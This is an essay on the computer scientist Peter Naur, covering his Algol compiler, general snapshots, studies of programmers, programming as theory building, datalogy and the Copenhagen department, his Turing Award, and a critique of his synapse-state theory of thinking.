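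Brinch Hansen calls the compiler "virtually error-free" in his nomination. A 1964 textbook by Brian Randell and Lawford Russell is better evidence, because they had built a rival compiler and still called GIER's "very successful". Sestoft adds that nobody developed low-level debugging tools for GIER because nobody needed them, though his source is a letter by Naur. Regnecentralen sold around fifty of the machines. Sestoft judges that the Nordic compilers had little influence abroad compared with the work of Bauer, Dijkstra and Hoare.

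### What is true at this point

While he was finishing the compiler papers, Naur also wrote about the readability of Algol programs. In 1963 he complained of "the incessant and unnecessary use" of the `go to` statement, which makes the computer jump to a label elsewhere in the program. He pointed out that a backward jump is often a `for` loop in disguise, and that the program becomes clearer when the programmer writes the loop. Knuth later identified this as the first published remark about harmful `go to` statements. Dijkstra's much better known letter, "Go to statements considered harmful", came out in 1968.

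Naur's general snapshots, of 1966, were another aid to reading. A general snapshot is a statement of how a program's variables are related at a given point, now called an assertion. The following program, an illustration and not Naur's own, finds the largest of three numbers, with the snapshots written as comments:

```
max := A[1];
for i := 2 step 1 until 3 do
begin
   comment P: max is the largest of A[1] to A[i-1];
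   if A[i] > max then max := A[i];
   comment Q: max is the largest of A[1] to A[i];
end;
comment R: max is the largest of A[1] to A[3];
```

With the numbers 3, 8 and 5, the run goes like this:

| i | max at P | A[i] | max at Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3, the largest of 3 | 8 | 8, the largest of 3 and 8 |
| 3 | 8, the largest of 3 and 8 | 5 | 8, the largest of 3, 8 and 5 |

Each row of the table is an ordinary snapshot, which describes one moment in one run. P, Q and R are general because they hold for any three numbers, and a reader can confirm this without running the program. P is true the first time, when i is 2 and max is A[1]. If P is true, then Q is true after the `if` statement, which replaces max exactly when A[i] is larger. Adding 1 to i turns Q into P for the next round. In the last round i is 3, so Q implies R.

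If the first line were `max := 0`, the program would still pass a test with 3, 8 and 5, giving 8. But P would be false at the start, because 0 is not the largest of a list that contains only 3. The answer would be wrong only for some other numbers. For 8, 3 and 5 the program would give 5, because it never reads A[1], and for −3, −8 and −5 it would give 0.

The American Robert Floyd published the same basic idea in 1967, in "Assigning meanings to programs". Dijkstra said that Naur had been first, around 1965, but that his article got too little attention because it appeared in *BIT*, a Nordic journal with a small circulation. A year between publications is weak evidence of who thought of it first, and the two men wanted different things from the idea. Floyd wanted a formal definition of what a program means, as a foundation for rigorous proofs. Naur said in his Turing lecture, forty years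 later, that snapshots make proofs possible but are far more important as "aids to the human reader". But he had called the 1966 article "Proof of algorithms by general snapshots", so he may have cared more about proof at the time than he remembered.

In 1969 he extended the idea to writing programs, under the name "action clusters". The programmer first chooses relations that should hold throughout the program, then writes actions in groups so that each group leaves those relations true. For example, if a program keeps a list and a count of its entries, the action that adds an entry and the action that increases the count belong in one cluster, and the rest of the program can rely on the count. The computer scientist Lampson (2023) still explains correctness proofs this way, using an "invariant", a statement about the program's variables that is always true.

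### Watching people program

In October 1968 the NATO Science Committee sponsored a conference on software engineering, and Naur and Randell edited its report. Dijkstra saw the conference as a turning point because people there admitted to a "software crisis". He thought this admission made programming an academic subject and turned it "from an intuitive activity into a formal one".

Dijkstra, Hoare and others were recommending structured programming, in which the programmer starts from a short, abstract description of the whole task and refines it step by step. But Naur thought that this reflected the experience of a few leading thinkers, and that nobody knew whether it helped average programmers. In 1972 he published a step-by-step record of how one person had developed a program. Two years later he tried the same with a class, as he reported in *What Happens During Program Development*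 (Naur, 1974).

The class was an elective course in Copenhagen titled "Data system development at a high level of consciousness", which caused some amusement. Twelve students began in February 1974 and eight finished in May. They solved three problems and wrote down their thoughts as they worked. The first problem, which Naur took from an unpublished paper by Dijkstra, was to divide a network of one-way connections into the largest possible groups in which every point can be reached from every other. The students spent between 5 and 15 hours on it and each produced about 15 pages of notes. Nine computed which points can be reached from which, and three traced paths through the network. Their programs were 36 to 149 lines long, and one did not solve the problem.

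Most of the effort went into playing with methods, alternating between describing an algorithm and trying it by hand on small cases. Dijkstra's own solution used no examples, and in the end he rejected them on principle. One student did begin as the structured programmers advised. By page 4 the student had a beautiful strategy of seven high-level actions, but gave it up the next day because it was too much trouble to carry out.

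Naur concluded that programmers' goals and personalities seemed to matter and needed more study. He reached no verdict on structured programming because the concepts and terms were too uncertain. He listed several limits of the experiment, including that the programs were all small and that writing everything down probably changed the way people worked. The experiment also cannot count as evidence that people differ too much for any one method to be best, because Naur assumed this from the start.

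He then studied formal notation in mathematics and in published program specifications, including a formal description of Algol 60. A formal specification states in a strict notation what a program must do. In 2007 Naur said he had "succeeded in demonstrating" that the claims for formal specifications as a tool for human programmers were unjustified. The diaries do not support this, since none of the twelve students had a formal specification to work from. Examining published specifications can show that particular ones are bad, but showing that good ones would be useless requires comparing programmers who use them with programmers who do not. If "unjustified" means only that the advocates had not proved their case, Naur's claim is better supported, because they had not made that comparison either.

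In *Intuition in Software Development*, Naur also argued that a program may satisfy its specification and still fail its user, because someone has to judge whether the specification fits the world, and no formal rule can settle that. He compared programs with cars, which people judge by whether they are in working order, not whether they are "correct". A car that meets every written criterion may still break down under stress that its driver considers normal.

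A formalist can accept all of this and answer that whether a program meets its specification is still worth knowing. Testing cannot establish it, because a program can behave in an infinite number of ways. Lampson points out that one can reason about all of them from the text of a sequential program, and P, Q and R cover every list of three numbers in this way. Dijkstra gave a second answer, using the notation that bears Naur's name. He praised Backus-Naur form as a helpful formalism, compact, unambiguous and open to "mechanical manipulation", and noted that within the decade people had mechanised the construction of parsers, the parts of compilers that analyse syntax. Naur did not deny that notations can reduce mistakes, but he thought their value depended on the programmer and the problem, and he objected to making them compulsory.

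### Programming as theory building

Naur's best-known statement of his own view of programming began as a lecture in Copenhagen in August 1984. *Programming as Theory Building* (Naur, 1985) proposes that the main product of programming is a theory in the programmers' heads, and that the program and its accompanying documents are secondary. Naur wrote that most people think of programming as producing those texts.

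He took the word "theory" from the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle. People who have a theory in this sense can do something well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. Naur listed three things that programmers with a theory of their program can do and that, in his view, go beyond anything they could write down:

- They can explain how each part of the program corresponds to something in the world, and why they left the rest of the world out.
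- They can say why each part is as it is. They may cite design rules, but they had to judge that those rules applied.
- They can see how a new demand resembles what the program already does, and so where a change belongs.

Naur's argument depends mostly on the third. Someone who knows Newton's laws only as formulas does not yet have Newton's theory, because they must also see that it applies to both a pendulum and a planet. Naur held that such similarities, like those between faces or the tastes of wines, cannot be reduced to rules. He concluded that no document can contain the theory.

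He offered two cases, from his own experience or from people with first-hand knowledge. In the first, group A had written a good compiler, and group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on another computer. Group B was highly motivated and received the annotated program, full documentation, written discussions of the design and personal advice. Even so, several of its main proposals ignored facilities that the documentation discussed at length, and added patches that would have ruined the compiler's structure. Group A saw this at once and suggested simple solutions within the existing design. Other programmers later took over the compiler without group A's help. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but shapeless additions had made it useless.

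The second case was a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring industrial production. The programmers who installed it and traced its faults had worked on it full time for years, since the design stage. They relied almost entirely on what they knew and on the annotated program text, and could not imagine any further documentation that would help. Customers' programmers, who had the documentation and full guidance, kept running into difficulties that the first group could easily resolve.

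Naur considered a program alive while a team that has its theory is in charge of it, and dead once that team breaks up, even if computers go on running it. He thought new programmers should learn by working closely with people who already have the theory, as one learns a musical instrument. He called reviving a dead program from its documents alone "strictly impossible". A new team should usually discard the old program text and solve the problem afresh, which he thought would cost no more than revival, though he gave no figures. He also rejected the idea of a right method for programming, because a theory has no fixed parts to build in a fixed order. He wanted programmers to have permanent positions with the status of engineers or lawyers.

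The cases support the advice about new team members better than they support the claim "strictly impossible". Group B's trouble shows that extensive, good documentation was not enough for one team, but not that no document could have helped. The fault-finders in the second case constantly used one, the annotated program. The argument from similarity also has a gap, because people may learn to recognise a similarity from written examples even if they can't define it, as physics students do with pendulums and planets.

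The essay *Holding A Theory*, by codepoetics, makes a related objection based on large language models, the AI systems that now write a great deal of code. The author agrees with Naur that such a model has no theory of the program and therefore tends to extend it in odd ways, much like group B. But the author argues that a program's text carries traces of part of its theory, and that the models are "rather inhumanly good" at following them. This is one programmer's impression, not a measurement. If it is right, Naur underestimated how much a reader can recover from the text alone.

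## Datalogy, the Copenhagen professorship and the Turing Award

Naur's work on compilers also led him to a university subject. Compilers look up names in tables, split strings of characters and move text between fast and slow storage, as do many programs unrelated to programming languages. From about 1965, as Sveinsdottir and Frøkjær explain in *Bibliography of Peter Naur* (1988), Naur saw Regnecentralen's solutions to such problems as examples of methods with wider uses. In 1966 he wrote a plan for a course on these methods. In a letter to the *Communications of the ACM* that July, he proposed calling the subject datalogy, "the science of the nature and use of data".

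### What counts as data

Naur explained the idea at length in a 1967 radio lecture, which Naur, Vinter and colleagues (2010) reprinted in *Den digitale revolution*, an anniversary book from his department. He started from the international definition, in which data represent facts or ideas in a formalised way, so that some process can communicate or manipulate them. His example was a sentence on the paper in front of him about a sunlit harvest scene hanging on the wall. The sentence represents a picture and a wall. It is formalised because it uses only about thirty letters and small irregularities in the ink don't matter. A listener who wrote it down would have the same sentence, letter for letter. Reading it aloud was the process, and the sounds and the radio signals were further data representing the same facts.

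The harvest picture itself is not data in this sense, since nobody would accept a copy as just as good as the original. Burning the page is a process, but it does not make the letters data, because the burning does not depend on what they represent.

Naur said that datalogy had no necessary connection with computers. In a report on a talk by Naur, Gee, who writes for the site I Programmer, says that Naur found the concept of computer science misleading and regarded data as a matter of human understanding.

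Datalogy's basic principle is that people should choose a representation to suit both the job and the tools they have. Naur's best example was the engineering drawing. Until about 1945, only people processed engineers' designs, and drawings suit human eyes. By 1967, engineers were using computers to develop some roads and ships with hardly any drawings. Naur expected resistance to this change because people tend to think a problem is inseparable from the form in which they have always seen it.

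The principle reappears in his 1974 textbook, *Concise Survey of Computer Methods*, which also uses the name "data science". *The 1970s*, a chapter of an online history of that term, quotes the book's definition, in which data science deals with data "once they have been established" and leaves the relation between data and what they represent to other fields. Naur did not keep to this boundary in his 1985 account of programming as theory building, where the first thing a programmer had to understand was how the program corresponded to the world.

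### A course and a department

Naur presented his core course at an international congress in 1968 and turned it into the textbook of 1974. Brinch Hansen lists the topics:

- data representation
- arithmetic
- searching and sorting
- finite-state analysis of text
- evaluation of expressions
- linked lists
- backing stores, such as GIER's drum
- the design of large data systems

In finite-state analysis, a program reads a text one character at a time and stores only which of a few states it is in. To count the words in a text of any length, it needs two states, "between words" and "inside a word". A letter that arrives between words switches the state and adds 1 to the count, and a space switches it back. In a linked list, each item contains the address of the next, so a program can insert an item without moving the others.

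These topics would also have suited a course called "computer science". The first volume of Knuth's *The Art of Computer Programming*, which became a standard work on such methods, also came out in 1968. Naur's choice of name had more effect on how Copenhagen taught the subject, with projects and close ties to other fields, than on its content.

The University of Copenhagen had set up a committee on computing in 1966. According to the university's *Foundation and the first years*, the committee recommended a shared data-processing centre, teaching in all faculties and a special line for mathematics students. A more ambitious plan of 1968 called for a professor as soon as possible and then a department. In 1969 the university invited Naur to take the chair, which made him Denmark's first professor of datalogy. The department, DIKU, opened in a basement in April 1970. It had more than 500 students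 and 40 employees, of whom 24 were instructors and only one was a professor. At first it belonged to no faculty, so that students could combine datalogy with the humanities or social sciences as easily as with mathematics. It joined the Faculty of Science in 1976.

Six months before the opening, Naur held a public meeting about what the new department should be. Those present decided that students would evaluate every course. Students worked in groups on real problems from early in their studies, with help from lecturers and older students. Naur never enjoyed running the department, and in 1971 it elected someone else to run it. A student, Flemming Sejergaard Olsen, ran it in 1972–73, and the Ministry of Education quickly had the law changed to prevent a student from doing so again.

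Naur's own research moved away from programming languages around this time. According to the University of Copenhagen's *New opportunities in research*, the American researcher Neil Jones came to DIKU in 1982 because of Naur's work on Algol 60, but by then Naur was studying how people work with programs.

Most accounts, including the university's obituary, give 1998 as the end of Naur's professorship. The curriculum vitae in the University of Copenhagen's *Peter Naur a founding father of computer science* gives 1999, although the text above it gives 1998. He turned 70 in October 1998, so he may have left around the turn of the year.

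Danes and Swedes still call computer science *datalogi*. "Data science" came into general use in English, but it refers to the analysis of data, with statistics at its centre.

### Computers and society

Naur received the G. A. Hagemann Medal in 1963. In 1966 the Danish broadcasting corporation gave him its Rosenkjær Prize for explaining difficult subjects to the public. The prize led to five radio lectures, broadcast in April and May 1967 and published that year as *Datamaskinerne og samfundet* ("Computers and society"; Naur, 1967).

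In 1967, when most Danes had never been near a computer, Naur made several forecasts that the University of Copenhagen calls "almost alarmingly accurate". He correctly expected everyone to use a computer every day, through something like an extended telephone service with a typewriter's keys and a television screen. He also expected digital payment, and in 2010 *Den digitale revolution* reported that cards and digital transactions had more or less replaced money in Denmark.

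His forecast for schools was much less accurate. Naur thought that all children should learn datalogy, just as they learn languages and mathematics even though few become linguists or mathematicians. Lessons would use familiar tasks such as spelling and looking things up in a register, and would introduce computers only at the end. Once this teaching was established, he said, the mystique around computers would "dissolve into nothing", and control over them would become an ordinary political matter rather than one for a small group of experts. In 2010 the same editors complained that Danes knew little about computing research, and that this ignorance extended all the way up through the education system.

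Naur's old department selected the entries in the university's list, so the list probably favours successes. The department also made the list's comparisons with Wikipedia and a Danish job-search site.

### The award

Brinch Hansen nominated Naur for the Turing Award in October 2002, with letters of support from 27 computer scientists, 13 of whom had won it. The ACM chose Naur for the 2005 award, making him the first Dane to win. The blog Computational Complexity reported the news in *ACM Awards* (2006) on 21 February 2006, although the ACM's press release is dated 1 March. The University of Copenhagen's *Peter Naur tildeles "datalogiens nobelpris"* (2006) announced that he would receive the award and 100,000 dollars from Intel in San Francisco on 20 May.

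The official citation is shorter than the nomination, and some of Brinch Hansen's grounds are missing from it:

| Grounds in the nomination | Wording of the citation |
|---|---|
| Programming language definition | "programming language design and the definition of Algol 60" |
| Formal syntax notation | Not named |
| Compiler construction | "compiler design" |
| Program assertions and structured programming | Perhaps part of "the art and practice of computer programming" |
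| Computer education | Not named |

The citation adds "design" to Naur's work on languages, which fits his draft of January 1960, although the committee designed much of the language. The citation's last phrase is broad enough to include theory building, which Brinch Hansen had not listed. He thought Naur's later essays wise but less influential than the work of the 1960s. The university's announcement did mention the idea that programming produces knowledge in programmers as well as finished programs.

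Brinch Hansen's nomination was advocacy by a former colleague, as he had learned his trade at Regnecentralen. He pointed out that eight people who had worked on Algol 60 or its successors already had the award, and called Naur's "long overdue". Those earlier awards show how highly the ACM valued the language, but not how much Naur contributed to it.

### An awkward laureate

In 1986 Naur received the IEEE Computer Society's Computer Pioneer Award and published an attack on Alan Turing's proposal to replace the question of whether machines can think with a test of whether a machine can answer typed questions so well that people take it for a human. Naur objected that Turing treated thinking as something that somebody or something does. He preferred the view of the American psychologist William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), that the first fact of psychology is that thinking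 goes on. This objection does little to weaken the test, which compares answers and needs no theory of what thinking is.

By the time of the award, Naur had left the ACM. He gave his account of the resignation in "Computing Versus Human Thinking", the lecture that the *Communications of the ACM* printed in January 2007. In November 1995 the same journal had published an article by the psychologist George Miller on WordNet, a database of English words. Miller wrote that nobody understood well how people choose between the senses of a word. Naur replied in a letter that speakers make no such choice, because a word's meaning comes from the associations it has for them at that moment. The editor refused to print the letter, and Naur resigned from the ACM.

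Also in 1995, *Computing Reviews* rejected his hostile review of a book on cognitive science. He published it elsewhere and stopped reviewing for the journal. The *Communications* also rejected his article "Computing as Science". Naur called the three rejections "ideological suppression", but he did not report the editors' reasons, and the rejections may have had other causes. The ACM later gave him the Turing Award and printed all these complaints.

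### Description and the synapse

Naur used the lecture to present his whole career as work on description. In about 1955 he had read Bertrand Russell's argument that astronomers are concerned with description rather than causes. He counted the Algol 60 report, general snapshots and theory building as further work on description. This account fits the works, though it is probably tidier than the career felt at the time.

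Naur then turned to describing thought. James had written that habits must depend on something plastic in the nervous system, meaning that it can change with use. In November 2003, while reading *The Integrative Action of the Nervous System* (1906) by the physiologist Charles Sherrington, Naur decided that the plastic parts were the synapses, the connections between nerve cells. He later called that day the climax of his career.

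Naur's synapse-state theory starts with about 100,000 nodes, one for each thing a person is acquainted with, such as their mother or Mozart. Every pair of nodes is connected by a synapse, making about five billion synapses. In a newborn child these synapses hardly conduct. Whenever two nodes are active together, the synapse between them conducts a little better, and if it goes unused, this improvement slowly fades over years. Other synapses connect the nodes to the senses and the muscles. Two further kinds of synapse boost a node that is already strongly active. One acts for about a second and accounts for attention, and the other acts for about twenty seconds and makes a thought linger.

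Naur's example is the question "When was Mozart's birthday?" The sounds activate the nodes for Mozart and for birthday. Mozart passes activity on to Salzburg, Salieri, symphony and 1756, and birthday to birth, date and 1756. Suppose, for illustration, that each connection delivers one unit and a node needs two to attract attention. Only 1756 receives two, so it comes to mind. Naur stressed that this process doesn't involve looking up an answer in a "memory" container. He had disliked the word "memory" even for a computer's store.

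Naur based the theory on little more than James, Sherrington and everyday experience. He gave no measurement to support the figure of 100,000 nodes and no experiment to test the theory against another. The Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb had proposed a similar rule for synapses in 1949, but Naur did not mention him in the lecture. Journals had rejected Naur's articles on the theory, so it first appeared in a journal when the lecture was published. He told his audience that a scientific breakthrough usually takes twenty years to win acceptance and that he was at the start of that period. The twenty years are almost over, and there is little sign that psychologists have adopted the theory. But in the ACM's obituary of Naur, the internet pioneer Vint Cerf remembered enjoying his ideas about the brain and thought he was "onto some very intriguing notions".

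### Can a computer be plastic?

In the lecture, Naur concludes that computing is a form of description, useful for describing many things but not human thinking. His reason is that thinking depends on the plasticity of the nervous system, whereas computers "have no plastic elements".

The computer scientist Lemire, in *Turing award recipient tears apart artificial intelligence*, replied that he did not see why a computer could not model the nervous system. He was more concerned about whether it could do so fast enough and without rounding errors building up. The objection is easy to make concrete. This piece of Algol, which is only an illustration, gives Naur's rule for the synapse between nodes a and b, with c as its conductivity:

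```
if excited[a] ∧ excited[b] then
   c[a,b] := c[a,b] + 0.1 × (1 - c[a,b])
```

If c starts at 0, it becomes 0.1 the first time both nodes are active, then 0.19, then 0.271, and after ten times it is about 0.65. The computer's circuits haven't changed, but the contents of its store have, so the program now behaves differently because of what has happened to it. Today's neural networks work on the same principle. They store huge numbers of connection strengths and change them during training, though usually to reduce errors in their answers and not by Naur's rule. The claim about plastic elements is therefore true only of the circuits, and the conclusion doesn't follow from it.

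Naur also said that human thinking needs a "non-digital form" of description. His own orbit program is a good argument against this, because it calculated the continuous motion of a minor planet on a digital machine. If the synapse-state theory is precise enough to be right or wrong, someone can write it as a program too.

A more modest claim survives, that psychologists who borrow concepts from ordinary computers, such as separate stores, look-ups and rules, may end up describing something people don't do. Naur made this kind of criticism of Miller. A program can also imitate a process without explaining it. Someone with a complete list of a neural network's connection strengths could calculate its answer to any question and still have no idea why it gave that answer. On Naur's principle from datalogy, the list is a good representation for a computer producing the answer but a bad one for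 a person trying to understand it.
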